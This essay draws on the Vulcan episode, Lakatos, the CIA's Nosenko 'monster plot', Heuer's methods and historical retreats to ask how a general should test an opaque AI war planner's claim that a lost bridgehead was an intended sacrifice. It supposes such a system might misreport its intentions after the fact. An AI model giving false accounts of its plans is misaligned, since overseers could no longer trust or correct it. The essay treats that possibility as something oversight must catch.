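Mercury seemed to present the same problem. The point of its orbit closest to the sun was shifting faster than Newton's theory predicted, by about 43 arcseconds a century, or just over a hundredth of a degree. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, or several small ones, between Mercury and the sun. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then reported that he had seen a dark body cross the sun that March. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) quotes Le Verrier's account of carefully inspecting the doctor's instruments and getting a detailed description of the sighting. Le Verrier was convinced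 and named the planet Vulcan.

He announced dates when Vulcan should cross the sun again, and when it failed to appear he recalculated its orbit. Other people reported sightings for the rest of the century. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) notes that the search for Vulcan was one reason for eclipse expeditions as late as 1908. Failed searches were easy to excuse because anything so close to the sun is hard to observe from Earth, as *A Search for Vulcanoids with the STEREO Heliospheric Imager* (2013) explains.

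In 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravity explained Mercury's motion without Vulcan, so this time the fault was in Newton's theory. According to Gillies, Einstein's theory implied an extra shift of 42.89 arcseconds a century, and the astronomer Simon Newcomb had measured 41.24, plus or minus 2.09.

Vulcan was a reasonable idea in 1859. The astronomer who had predicted Neptune proposed it using the same method, and other people could test it. But while observers found Neptune within four months of the June prediction, they still had not found Vulcan after half a century. The many false sightings of Vulcan also suggest that the people who check a planner's prediction should not be the ones who most want it to come true.

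### The same test for a lost bridgehead

Similarly, the claim that a military setback was an intended sacrifice deserves credit only if it predicts a further observable gain by a stated date and that gain then appears. This rule works even when no one can follow the planner's reasoning because, as Lakatos said, a theory's value depends on its support in facts, not on whether anyone understands it.

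Suppose the system replies on day 5 that the enemy will now move troops north, which will allow the army's southern column to capture a road junction just outside the port by day 10. The troop movement alone would be rather weak support, because an enemy who has just beaten a brigade may send more troops north to finish it off, whether or not the system planned the defeat. Capturing the junction is a better test if the staff did not think the column could do it. They should write down their own forecast on day 5, because on day 10 they will be tempted to say that the junction was always going to fall.

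If the junction does not fall, the explanation gets no credit and the loss of the bridgehead still counts against the plan. The system may nevertheless have intended the loss, since a deliberate sacrifice can fail.

A known fact can sometimes count as a new prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem for Lakatos's rule. Mercury's odd motion was already known by 1915, so under the rule Einstein's explanation of it should have earned no credit, but nearly everyone thought it did. Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact also counts if no rival theory predicts it and the scientist did not design the theory to explain it. Similarly, the system could earn credit on day 5 for predicting something scouts had reported on day 4, as long as it had never received their report.

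A series of successful predictions doesn't guarantee progress toward the original goal. Lakatos complained that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had set out to show how facts support scientific theories but ended up solving technical problems about drawing colored balls from an urn, many of them created by his own earlier work. Similarly, a system might correctly predict that the army will recapture a hill, a supply depot and a bridge that it lost because of the system's own orders. To count as progress, a gain has to bring the army closer to the port.

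### Where plans differ from theories

When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers had good reason to protect Newton's theory, because it had been predicting the movements of planets and comets for more than a century. The plan for the port has no such record because an army can carry it out only once, though the planner may have one from earlier campaigns or exercises. The hard core here, if there is one, is the belief that the system plans better than the staff, and that belief can survive one bad plan.

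Le Verrier could publish Neptune's predicted position because doing so would not affect where the planet was. A planner trying to deceive an enemy has to keep its predictions secret, which makes them hard to credit afterwards. The English mathematician John Couch Adams also calculated where the unseen planet should be, and his supporters later said he did so months before Le Verrier. But Adams published nothing on it until after the discovery. Krajnović reports that the note supposedly proving his priority carries only a vague date, "October 1845", in different handwriting from the rest. Accepting a system's claim on day 5 that the loss was always part of the plan requires the same kind of trust.

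Le Verrier also had no influence over Neptune's position, whereas the system commands the army whose results it predicts. Popper begins his chapter with a line from Anthony Trollope about a man who had predicted evil consequences and was now working for "the verification of his own prophecies". He used the term Oedipus effect for the way a prediction can influence the event it predicts, because an oracle's prophecy set off the events that led Oedipus to kill his father. A system that has forecast the loss of a bridgehead can cause that loss by sending the artillery elsewhere. It therefore deserves less credit for a correct forecast of a loss than someone with no control over the battle would.

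The test requires the forecast of a gain because gains are harder to arrange than losses. An army can give up a road junction whenever it likes, but it can capture one only if the enemy fails to stop it. It is good if the system works hard to make the forecast come true, unless it strips the rest of the front of troops to do so.

Watching the enemy cannot fully show whether the system intended the loss. The system might have blundered on day 5, noticed that the enemy had overreached, and correctly predicted that the junction would fall. Or it might have planned a real sacrifice on day 1 that failed because the enemy commander did not respond as expected. The system would pass the test in the first case and fail it in the second. That may be acceptable when the general is deciding about the second brigade and mainly needs to know whether the plan is working. But the test is a poor way to judge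 whether the system tells the truth about its intentions. For that, the general needs a record of what the plan contained on day 1.

### Protection with a time limit

Defenders of the system can also cite the history of astronomy against an impatient general. Copernicus's theory of 1543, that the Earth goes around the sun, implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers' instruments were not good enough to detect this shift until 1838. Lakatos wanted scientists to treat young research programs leniently, since they may take decades to produce results. A general who abandoned every plan at the first setback would rarely finish a campaign, and would be especially likely to abandon plans that begin with a deliberate loss.

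Lakatos did not say how long this leniency should last. His friend Paul Feyerabend argued that if Lakatos's rules required scientists to abandon degenerating programs, they would abandon some that were about to recover. If the rules required nothing, they could be used to criticize a program but not to stop it. Lakatos replied that he was appraising programs, not giving advice, and that scientists could stay with a failing one if they were honest about its record. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the problem as still open.

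Scientists can leave a problem open, because some astronomers can keep looking for Vulcan while others try a new theory of gravity. The general has only one army and can't put off giving orders, so a practical solution is to set a time limit. For example, the general might continue the campaign despite losing the bridgehead, but abandon the plan if the enemy still holds the junction on day 10. This will sometimes stop a plan that would have succeeded on day 12, so the limit should depend on how much the army stands to lose by waiting.

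A planner can also accept a deadline more easily than Copernicus could, because he had no way to know when someone would build a good enough telescope. A system that gave up a bridgehead on purpose should be able to estimate roughly when the benefit will arrive, because its later orders depend on that benefit. If it cannot give even a rough date, that is a reason to doubt that it planned the sacrifice.

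The general can protect the plan until day 10 without approving every order in it. The second brigade can stay on the near bank until then unless the system can show that taking the junction depends on a second crossing.

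## The CIA's belief in a Soviet master plot

The general's deadline works because it tests the system's prediction of what should happen by day 10. In the 1960s, a group of senior officers at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) held a theory with no such deadline. They believed that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had a spy high up in the CIA and was sending false defectors to protect him. These defectors brought genuine secrets, which the officers explained as intended sacrifices by the KGB. The believers called the scheme the master plot, and colleagues who saw the damage later called it the monster plot.

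The CIA's belief in the plot is unusually well documented for a mistake of this kind, because the agency kept reinvestigating it. Its officers wrote six major studies of the central case. John Hart came out of retirement to write the fifth, *The Monster Plot* (1976). Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who followed the affair in the 1960s and at first believed in the plot, wrote *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* for the agency's in-house journal in 1987. Clark posted a transcription of it on an internet forum in *The Fallacies of Howard J. Osborn and Richards J. Heuer, et al*.

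### Two defectors

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected in Helsinki in December 1961. He warned that the KGB would send someone to discredit him, and James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, listened closely. Royden (2011), in *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"*, traces Angleton's outlook partly to wartime London, where he learned how the British had turned German spies against Germany.

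In June 1962 a second KGB officer, Yuriy Nosenko, approached the CIA in Geneva. The officers who met him cabled headquarters that he had proved he was genuine. Golitsyn soon saw Nosenko's information and suspected he was a plant. Nosenko had described about ten KGB operations that Golitsyn had already reported, although the two men had worked in different branches. He also said the KGB had caught Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the CIA, by intercepting letters that an American embassy officer mailed in Moscow. Anyone who already thought that a mole inside the CIA had betrayed Popov could see this as a story meant to protect the mole.

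Nosenko returned to Geneva in January 1964 and asked to defect. He now said that he had been in charge of the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had killed President Kennedy two months earlier, and that the KGB had never had anything to do with Oswald. In April the CIA locked Nosenko up and held him for more than three years, much of that time in isolation, while interrogators tried to make him admit that the KGB had sent him. He never did, though he admitted lying about his rank and some other matters.

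### Confirmation as a mark against a source

Hart shows how the CIA's Soviet division came to trust a report less when an independent source confirmed it, whereas intelligence officers normally trust it more. Nosenko had suggested the CIA try to recruit two old friends of his, Vladimir Suslov, a senior United Nations official in New York, and Vasiliy Vakhrushev, a Soviet diplomat in Paris. Both drank too much, had marital troubles and enjoyed life in the West, and the CIA had separate information that they might be open to an approach. In a July 1964 memorandum, quoted in the CIA study, the division argued that the other reports about Suslov supported "our suspicion that he is being offered to us".

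Part of this reasoning is valid. Suppose an independent source would describe Suslov as discontented with probability 0.6 if he could be recruited and 0.1 if he couldn't. The likelihood ratio is 6, which is strong evidence that he could be. But if the KGB controls both sources, it can make the second agree with the first whether or not the story is true, and the ratio falls to 1. Hart objected that the theory treated every source this way. If any defector or agent might be part of a single Soviet plot, the CIA had no independent sources left, and no report could count for or against the plot.

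The memorandum goes further by treating agreement as evidence against Nosenko. That can also be reasonable, since a planted story may be suspiciously well supported, but then an unconfirmed report should have counted in his favor, and it did not. Heuer's 1987 article describes how Nosenko's accusers gave him no credit for reporting an operation that another defector had already revealed, because the KGB knew it had lost that one anyway. If nobody had heard of the operation, they called his information doubtful because they could not confirm it. Spee described the same kind of reasoning in witch trials, but here the same office made both arguments.

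As the value of the information from Nosenko and other suspect sources grew, diehard believers concluded that the deception must be more important than they had thought, and the mole more senior. Over the years, the people suspected of being the mole included the head of the Soviet division, the head of counterintelligence and the director of the CIA.

Nobody ever wrote the theory down in full. According to Hart, Angleton preferred to talk, and selectively shared evidence to support whatever point he was making. In all his years in charge, his staff never produced a complete, documented report on a threat they thought endangered the whole Western alliance. Tennent Bagley, the officer who built the case against Nosenko, relied on a technique he called "mirror reading", but Hart's team searched thousands of pages without finding a definition of it.

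Officers who doubted Nosenko wrote about him at length, but their papers left out the supposed mole and the other suspect sources. Most of his defenders accepted the same limits. So for years the two sides argued about Nosenko's life story, while the formal assessments omitted the theory that made it look sinister. Hart reports that when analysts got access to Angleton's files after his departure, the files did not support Angleton's central claims.

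### What the theory cost

Nearly all the CIA's best Soviet agents before 1970 had volunteered. A theory that made every volunteer a likely plant therefore cast doubt on the CIA's main source of agents, and veterans told Royden that it paralyzed operations. Neither Hart nor anyone else could say how many agents and defectors the CIA had lost, because people it turned away or frightened off left little trace in its files. Hart also lacked time to examine all the damage and relied on a few cases.

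Yuriy Loginov was one of the agents the CIA lost because of this belief. He was a KGB officer who traveled under false identities. He volunteered to the CIA in 1961 and later gave it a top secret KGB manual on recruiting Americans. Because he also said things that supported Nosenko, the CIA took him to be part of the plot. It arranged for South Africa to arrest him, interrogated him there for months and got no confession. It then encouraged his inclusion in a prisoner exchange, though he pleaded against it. In July 1969 he resisted for four hours at the exchange point before his captors handed him to the KGB. Later reports suggested that the Soviets may have executed him.

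The search for the mole also ruined careers inside the CIA. When Golitsyn defected, he knew of one agent in the CIA, code-named Sasha, and remembered a surname that began with K and ended in "ski". Peter Karlow, a CIA officer, had been born Klibanski. The FBI investigated him and concluded in 1963 that he was not Sasha, but the CIA pressed him to resign anyway. Angleton later let Golitsyn read personnel files, and by October 1964 Golitsyn was naming five moles and saying there might be 30. The FBI agreed with him about one, a former contract agent named Igor Orlov. The career of another, Richard Kovich, stalled although there was no evidence against him. Congress eventually compensated Karlow and Kovich's family. Golitsyn also named David Murphy, the head of the Soviet division, who believed in the plot.

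The CIA kept trying to use some of the suspected plants. In November 1964 Richard Helms, then head of clandestine operations, asked what the division hoped to gain from Vakhrushev if it thought the KGB was offering him. His officers replied that they could take whatever the KGB was willing to sacrifice and sort the good from the bad. Helms said they had already spent months trying to do that with Nosenko.

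### Why deception is so hard to disprove

Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, explains why able people get stuck in such a theory. People dislike explaining events by chance or muddle. They overestimate how far other governments act on a coherent plan, and deception is the most coherent plan of all. Analysts also like to find deception because detecting it makes them look clever. Once they assume deception, they can fit almost any evidence to it, which makes the idea "almost immune to disconfirmation". His example is Nosenko.

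Leonard McCoy, a CIA officer who defended Nosenko, thought Murphy had turned to the master plot to make sense of a long run of failures. A man Murphy tried to recruit in Vienna had publicly thrown beer in his face. The Soviets had discovered the tunnel from which the CIA tapped their telephone lines in Berlin, and a kidnapping in Tokyo had gone wrong. McCoy was an opponent guessing at Murphy's motives, but the guess is plausible. Losing to a brilliant enemy is less painful than losing through one's own mistakes. For the same reason, a military staff that has lost two brigades might find it comforting to believe that a brilliant planner on its own side intended the loss.

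People can explain away contrary evidence when they trust a source just as well as when they suspect one. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German spies it controlled, hoping to make the others look more reliable. The British had him act more and more obviously like a double agent, but the Germans still refused to believe that he had changed sides.

Heuer also reports figures collected by Barton Whaley, who studied 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases in which someone tried it, and in 79% of the cases the deceiver exploited what the victim already believed. The victim received some warning in every case. Because Whaley selected cases of surprise or deception, he probably missed attempts that failed early, so the success rate is likely too high.

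In ten of Whaley's cases, detailed plans for an attack fell into the enemy's hands before it began. The enemy believed all five sets that were fake and dismissed four of the five genuine ones as fakes. It judged correctly once in ten tries, when guessing would have produced about five correct answers. Ten cases are few, and again they come from a collection of successful surprises. But they suggest that telling people to be more suspicious won't help much, since the victims were already suspicious, mostly of the wrong documents. Heuer expected this, because alert analysts reject whatever doesn't fit their expectations, which a good fake is designed to match.

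Historians also tend to overlook false alarms, since there is little to write about a deception that never took place. Heuer found one from November 1977, when Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack.

### Five ways to judge a defector

Heuer's 1987 article sorts the arguments about Nosenko into five approaches. An analyst can look for a motive for deception, look for anomalies in the story, compare it with a source known to be reliable, weigh what the enemy would have had to give up for the deception, or make predictions and see whether they come true. Heuer thinks a complete analysis needs all five, but the CIA's factions mostly used whichever approaches suited their jobs.

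It was easy to find a motive for the plot. The KGB had placed agents at the heart of British and West German intelligence, and it would have gained a great deal by protecting one in the CIA. But a motive shows only what an enemy might do. Heuer notes that most people have both the motive and the opportunity to cheat on their taxes, which doesn't prove that they do.

Checking a source against a known one fails if the analyst is wrong about the known one. The CIA was certain that Nosenko was a plant, so it judged other sources against him and condemned about a dozen, including Loginov, largely because they agreed with him.

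Anomalies made up most of the case against Nosenko. Bagley's report of February 1967 ran to 835 pages and listed hundreds of gaps and contradictions. Many came from the CIA's own errors. The transcripts of the 1962 meetings, for instance, misidentified a repairman of code machines as a mechanic, and when Nosenko corrected this in 1964, his interrogators accused him of changing his story. He also called himself a *zamestitel*, which can mean something closer to an assistant, but they translated it as "deputy" and faulted him for not knowing what an American deputy would know.

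Other anomalies were real but did not help show whether Nosenko was a genuine defector. He gave three different dates for joining the KGB, but a trained impostor would surely have learned the date. Nosenko was in fact hiding a failed exam in Marxism-Leninism that had delayed his graduation. Heuer concluded that a great many of the anomalies fitted a genuine defector as well as a false one. An anomaly that is equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying a hundred such ratios still gives 1.

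In 1968, after new managers had taken over the Soviet division, three of its officers with different views went back to the original records. If any one of them considered an anomaly important, the other two had to address it. They quickly agreed that all but 14 of the anomalies on Bagley's list were insignificant. In January 1969 they split two to one in favor of Nosenko. A vote that close does not settle much, but all three had moved toward Nosenko's side. One had initially thought that the KGB sent him. The dissenter, who had been a leading advocate of the master plot, had become much less sure.

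The rule they used would suit a staff arguing about an opaque planner, because it stops either side from winning by sheer volume. It keeps a defender from obscuring the loss of the bridgehead with 800 pages of simulations, and a critic from piling up trivial complaints.

### How much would the KGB give away?

Nosenko's supporters relied mainly on what Heuer calls cost accounting, the reasoning that an operation is probably not a deception if the enemy would lose more from it than it could possibly gain. Nosenko identified or gave leads to some 238 Americans and about 200 other foreigners the KGB had taken an interest in, and named about 2,000 KGB officers. When Bruce Solie of the CIA's Office of Security questioned him again in 1967 and 1968, this time in a friendly way, the results helped the FBI open at least nine new cases.

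Bagley replied that the KGB had given away only what it had already lost. Golitsyn, for example, had reported that there were microphones in the US embassy in Moscow. But he hadn't said where they were, while Nosenko said which offices they were in and where in those offices. Acting on Nosenko's details, the State Department tore out walls and found 52 microphones, 47 of them still working.

This approach led to the right answer about Nosenko, but Heuer notes its limits. An analyst has to know how much the enemy would be willing to sacrifice, and there may always be a goal that justifies the loss. Cost accounting is therefore most likely to fail when the stakes are highest, which is also when a real deception is most likely. A large sacrifice is evidence against deception, but the approach can't show that a source is deceptive just because the enemy gave up little, since many honest sources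 have little to tell. The same question of how much a goal is worth sacrificing will apply to an AI planner that keeps describing its losses as intended.

The best version of the argument appeared in none of the studies. Everyone had agreed to judge Nosenko on his own, so nobody added up what all the suspect sources had given away. One former believer told Heuer that he began to doubt the plot when he learned that an East European officer had been handing over important Warsaw Pact military documents for years. The KGB might give up some old spy cases to protect a mole, but it was much harder to believe that it would also give up its side's military secrets. Each loss in a series can seem acceptable when it is explained separately, so the general should add up all the losses on the northern front.

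### Predictions nobody wrote down

Heuer's last approach is to treat the deception as a hypothesis and test its predictions. Nobody explicitly tested the master plot this way, but its believers did have expectations. They thought Nosenko would confess and his leads would point to spies whom the KGB no longer needed. They also expected investigators to find the mole, who had to be one of a limited number of officers.

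The first two did not happen, and the third was only partly right, since a significant number of the spies turned out to be valuable. None of this was decisive. Suppose a trained KGB agent had an even chance of holding out under years of interrogation, while a genuine defector would almost never confess falsely. Nosenko's failure to confess should then have roughly halved the odds that he was a plant, taking someone who was 90% sure down to 82%. Several small changes like this add up when they are in the same direction. Heuer lost his own faith in the theory in roughly this way, as "one by one, various expectations failed to materialize".

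Golitsyn made one prediction that seemed to come true. He said that the KGB would send someone, and Nosenko appeared. This was not a severe test, because KGB officers had defected before and others were likely to follow. Golitsyn had also predicted, more specifically, that the newcomer would try to discredit him, but Nosenko never said a bad word about Golitsyn. In three of the most important cases that both men had reported, Nosenko's fuller information allowed Western services to shut the KGB operation down.

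Heuer argues that writing predictions down makes it harder for analysts to explain away their mistakes. An analyst who has never said what to expect may not even notice being wrong. The method needs a continuing series of events to predict. This was a problem with a prisoner in a cell, but a thirty-day campaign provides new events every day.

### What the believers had right

Large deceptions of this kind do exist. In the 1920s the Soviet secret police controlled the Trust, a supposed underground movement that attracted Russian exiles and support from Western intelligence services. Between 1948 and 1952 the Polish security service ran WiN, a resistance organization that the Americans and British were secretly backing. In the Double Cross operation, the British identified virtually every German agent in England and used many of them to mislead Germany. Angleton knew all three histories well.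 He had also met regularly with Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who turned out to be a Soviet spy. Heuer still thought in 1987 that it would have been irresponsible not to consider a master plot, and that the mistake was to stop questioning it.

These precedents raise the starting probability of a deception, but they don't closely resemble the master plot. Hart found no record of the Soviet Union ever penetrating a major Western government through an openly Soviet defector. The known deceptions also produced visible results. The Soviets arrested the Trust's leaders and broke the opposition, and the Polish government dismantled WiN and had its leaders boast about the deception in public. The supposed master plot required the Soviets to keep accepting losses for more than ten years, and nobody could identify what the KGB had gained from them.

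Some of the case against Nosenko survives. His account of Oswald still seems odd, because it is hard to see why the KGB would take no interest in a former US Marine radar operator who wanted to live in the Soviet Union. Hart defended Nosenko before Congress in 1978 but called this part of his story "incredible". Heuer criticizes Hart for attacking the conduct of Bagley's side without really answering its arguments. Bagley never accepted the verdict. In 1981 he sent the new CIA director a long paper arguing that Nosenko was a plant. The director asked Jack Fieldhouse to investigate, and Fieldhouse rebutted the paper point by point. Bagley made his case again in a book, *Spy Wars* (2007). Helms seems to have been torn, since he gave Bagley a medal for unmasking Nosenko and about four years later gave Solie one for rehabilitating him.

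The reaction against Angleton may have done harm too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviets in 1985, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. An editor's note before Heuer's article suggests that the clearing of Nosenko contributed to years of reluctance to suspect Ames. This is hard to prove, but it is plausible that few people wanted another mole hunt. Angleton had always insisted that Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the Americans, was really working for the KGB. The Soviets arrested and executed Polyakov after Ames and an FBI officer, Robert Hanssen, betrayed him, which helped to show that Angleton was wrong.

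### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Heuer moved from operations to research on how analysts think, and CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer* records that he led what became its Methods and Forecasting Division. In his 1981 paper, he argued that analysts ask whether evidence fits the theory they already hold and forget that it may fit other theories just as well. He developed this argument into a procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) describes Heuer's work as still widely influential.

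The analyst lists every reasonable hypothesis and all the important evidence, then draws a table and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. Items that fit every hypothesis equally well drop out. The analyst then tries to reject hypotheses, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favor. The last steps are to check how far the result depends on a few items and to list future events that would change it. For the bridgehead on day 9, the table might look like this:

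| Evidence | Intended sacrifice | Sound plan, bad luck | Failing plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridgehead fell | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Most of the bridging equipment was on the far bank | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Enemy reserves have not moved north | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |

The first row drops out, and the intended sacrifice ranks last because of the other two. But the system's defenders can fill in the table differently by saying that the equipment had to be there to make the lure convincing, and that the reserves will move on day 15. Both entries then become "consistent", and the sacrifice ranks as high as its rivals. A theory that can explain everything never has evidence against it, so a method that favors theories with little evidence against them may favor the master plot. Filling in the table before the evidence arrives helps,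 because the defenders then have to say on day 5 what they expect of the reserves. Using probabilities also helps, because "inconsistent" covers both a mild surprise and a near impossibility.

ACH is widely taught, but researchers have tested it little, and the results are not encouraging. In a trial published in 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on the same problem. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favoring what one already believes, was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. In 2020 Christopher Karvetski and Mandel gave more than 200 people a set of cases with evidence of varying reliability. Those who used ACH did not give more coherent probabilities than those who used no method.

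These were short exercises with the hypotheses supplied, and no participant had spent years defending one of them. They do not show whether ACH would have helped the CIA in 1964, when getting Angleton to write his theory down was harder than weighing the evidence.

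## Retreats and losses called intentional in past wars

Angleton never wrote his theory down, so nobody could compare it with what the KGB did next. Armies write down much more, and a battle order reaches many people who may survive to describe it. So historians can sometimes find out whether a commander meant to retreat or accept a loss by checking what anyone wrote or ordered beforehand.

Evidence supports only one of three well-known claims that a retreat or loss was intentional. An American general in 1781 did tell his men to fall back. Russia's government said in 2022 that its withdrawal from Kyiv was planned, but captured orders describe a plan to take the city. In the 1970s, three authors claimed that Winston Churchill had knowingly let German bombers destroy Coventry, but records show that he expected them to attack London.

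### Two retreats at Cowpens

In January 1781, during the American Revolution, a British force under Banastre Tarleton was chasing Daniel Morgan's army through South Carolina. Morgan stopped to fight at a cattle pasture called the Cowpens. Many of his men were militia, part-time soldiers of the sort who had run from bayonet charges in earlier battles, and he planned for them to retreat. The National Park Service's *Battle of Cowpens* describes how he asked the militia for two volleys and promised that they could then fall back behind John Eager Howard's regular troops, about 150 yards to the rear. On January 17 they fired and fell back, and the British pursued them. Morgan won in less than an hour. The British lost 110 dead and around 600 captured, while Morgan counted 12 dead on his own side.

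The written evidence for the order comes from after the battle. Two days later, in *Daniel Morgan's Report on Battle of Cowpens*, Morgan told his superior that the militia had retreated "agreeable to orders". On its own, this would be little better as evidence than the system's reply about the bridgehead. But Morgan had spent the night before the battle going from campfire to campfire, talking through the plan with the men who would carry it out. If he had made the order up afterwards, hundreds of people could have contradicted him. His troop placement also fits the order. His best infantry stood behind the militia, and his cavalry waited behind the infantry, out of the enemy's fire but close enough to charge.

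Later that morning Howard's regulars also retreated, which nobody had planned. The British line was longer than Howard's and was curling around his right, so he told the company at that end to turn and face it. The men misunderstood and fell back, and the rest of the line followed, assuming he had ordered a general retreat. In a letter quoted in the National Museum of the United States Army's *Cowpens*, Howard called the retreat "accidental but was very fortunate". The British thought they had won and rushed forward in disorder. When they were within 30 yards, the Americans turned, fired and charged with bayonets, and Tarleton's army collapsed.

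The two retreats must have looked much the same to Tarleton. Morgan could have claimed that he had intended both, and after such a victory few people would have argued. Instead he reported that the enemy's numbers had "obliged us to change our Position". Because he admitted that the British forced one retreat, it is easier to believe him when he says that he ordered the other.

It is less clear whether the planned retreat did any good. The historian Lawrence Babits thinks Morgan's successive lines absorbed the shock of the British attack. Runyan and Harris (2025), in *Morgan's Victory at the Cowpens*, found no eyewitness account suggesting that the militia weakened the British, and they suspect that pushing the militia back so easily made Tarleton's men charge harder. They credit the victory to what Morgan called a "fortunate volley" from the regulars. That phrase is weak evidence of luck,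 because the copy of his report in the papers of the Continental Congress has "brisk Fire" instead. Howard's letter is better evidence that luck played a large part.

If Runyan and Harris are right, Morgan's planned retreat may have helped him mainly by making the British overconfident. So even proof that a commander intended a retreat does not show that it worked, or that it worked for the reason the commander had in mind.

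### The withdrawal from Kyiv

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and its troops were soon fighting on the edge of Kyiv. By early April they had left the area. Russia gave more than one official explanation for the withdrawal, including "goodwill", a label that Russian Telegram channels used.

On March 25, 2022, Sergei Rudskoi of the Russian General Staff said the army had weakened Ukraine's forces enough to concentrate on its main goal, the Donbas region in the east, according to Interfax's *Main objectives of first stage of special operation in Ukraine generally accomplished*. The Journal, an Irish news site, reports that he also said Russia had not initially planned to storm Ukraine's cities. Four days later, during peace talks in Istanbul, a deputy defense minister gave a diplomatic reason for pulling back. The Moscow Times' *Russia to 'Drastically' Wind Down Military Presence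 Near Kyiv, Chernihiv* (2022) quotes him as saying that Russia would reduce its operations near Kyiv to "increase mutual trust".

The next day the defense ministry's spokesman called it a "planned regrouping", DW reported. Realnoe Vremya's *Russian Defence Ministry* carries the ministry's full explanation. The ministry said the plan had been to make Ukraine concentrate its forces around Kyiv and other large cities, and to damage those forces so badly there that they could not be used in the Donbas. It said the army had now completed these tasks.

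Russia later gave a diplomatic explanation again for its spring 2022 retreat from Kyiv. In an interview covered by Report's *Peskov*, President Putin's spokesman said Putin had ordered the withdrawal to create good conditions for the talks. In July 2023 Putin told African leaders that Russia had left because it "was asked to", according to Meduza's *Putin explains Russia’s spring 2022 retreat from Kyiv* (2023).

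The two kinds of explanation are hard to reconcile. If the troops near Kyiv had finished their work, Russia conceded little by withdrawing them. A real concession would mean the positions were still worth holding. A defender of the Russian account could reply that Russia gave up little but the withdrawal was still valuable to Ukraine, and the public statements alone can't rule that out.

Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, analyzed captured copies of the invasion orders for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. The orders put the main effort in the north, where one group of forces was to attack Kyiv along the west bank of the Dnipro River and another was to surround it from the east. Russia expected to finish the invasion in ten days. A schedule that the Ukrainians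 captured near Kyiv in March had one tank army dealing with "individual scattered units" by day 10.

Russia's defense ministry said the attack on Kyiv was meant to keep Ukrainian troops away from the Donbas. The captured plan was almost the reverse. Attacks in the Donbas were supposed to hold the Ukrainian army there, while a deception operation kept it from reinforcing Kyiv. The deception largely worked, and the Russians outnumbered the defenders 12 to 1 north of the capital. An attack meant to draw troops away from the Donbas has to attract them, but Russia had designed this one to meet as few defenders as possible.

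Russia had also prepared to stay, which a feint would not have required. Its security service had drawn up lists of Ukrainians to kill, intimidate or recruit, and riot police were to help control protests.

The Russian plan to take Kyiv did not include a withdrawal. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found no fallback options in it and no points at which commanders were to reconsider. They describe how the Russian commander west of the Dnipro tried to break through and cut the roads into Kyiv, while his troops took huge casualties and came close to being encircled. Russia decided to leave once it was clear that its forces on the east bank would not surround the city either.

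This evidence has limits. Two of the four authors, including a Ukrainian general, took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions. Much of their data is secret, and they call their work testimony, not scholarship. The captured orders may not show everything Putin's inner circle had in mind. The planners kept the invasion so secret that even deputy heads of branches in the Russian General Staff learned of it only days beforehand. A defender could argue that even fewer people knew the real plan, which was to use Kyiv as a lure. In that case, Russia's leaders would have had to prepare the occupation of a capital in detail, and mislead their own generals about it, to attract defenders whom their own deception was keeping away.

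Parts of the official story were true. The troops did regroup, and Russia went on to make gains in the Donbas. The fighting around Kyiv also tied down Ukrainian special forces, artillery and newly formed battalions. A failed attack can easily have useful effects like these, so a benefit after a loss does not show that anyone planned it.

### Churchill and Coventry

On the night of November 14, 1940, German bombers devastated the English city of Coventry. According to a story many people still believe, Churchill knew the target from Ultra, the intelligence Britain got by breaking German codes. He supposedly left the city undefended so that the Germans wouldn't realize their codes were broken.

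McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces the story that Churchill knew of the Coventry raid in advance and let it happen to three books of the 1970s, which disagree with one another. F. W. Winterbotham, a former Royal Air Force officer writing from memory, said that the name Coventry appeared in a decoded message at three in the afternoon on the day of the raid. Anthony Cave Brown wrote that Churchill knew two days ahead. William Stevenson wrote that an intelligence chief called Intrepid brought Churchill the news and advised him to let the city burn.

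Britain had some warning of the raid. According to a British Air Staff note reproduced in The National Archives' *"Moonlight Sonata" and Operation "Cold Water" October-November 1940*, officials learned on November 11 that a German prisoner had told his roommate the whole German bomber force would attack Coventry and Birmingham around the full moon, between the 15th and the 20th. The same day, another source revealed plans for a giant raid code-named Moonlight Sonata. By November 12, Air Intelligence had learned that the raid had three alternative target areas.

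McIver explains that the Air Ministry thought the prisoner was talking about a different raid, though in hindsight his remark seems to reveal the answer. Its analysts had a captured map marked with four target areas, all in the south of England, and concluded that Moonlight Sonata was aimed mainly at London. A message decoded early on November 12 pointed to Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham, but it didn't mention Moonlight Sonata, and nobody connected the two. Whaley likewise found that the victims in his cases of surprise always had some warning.

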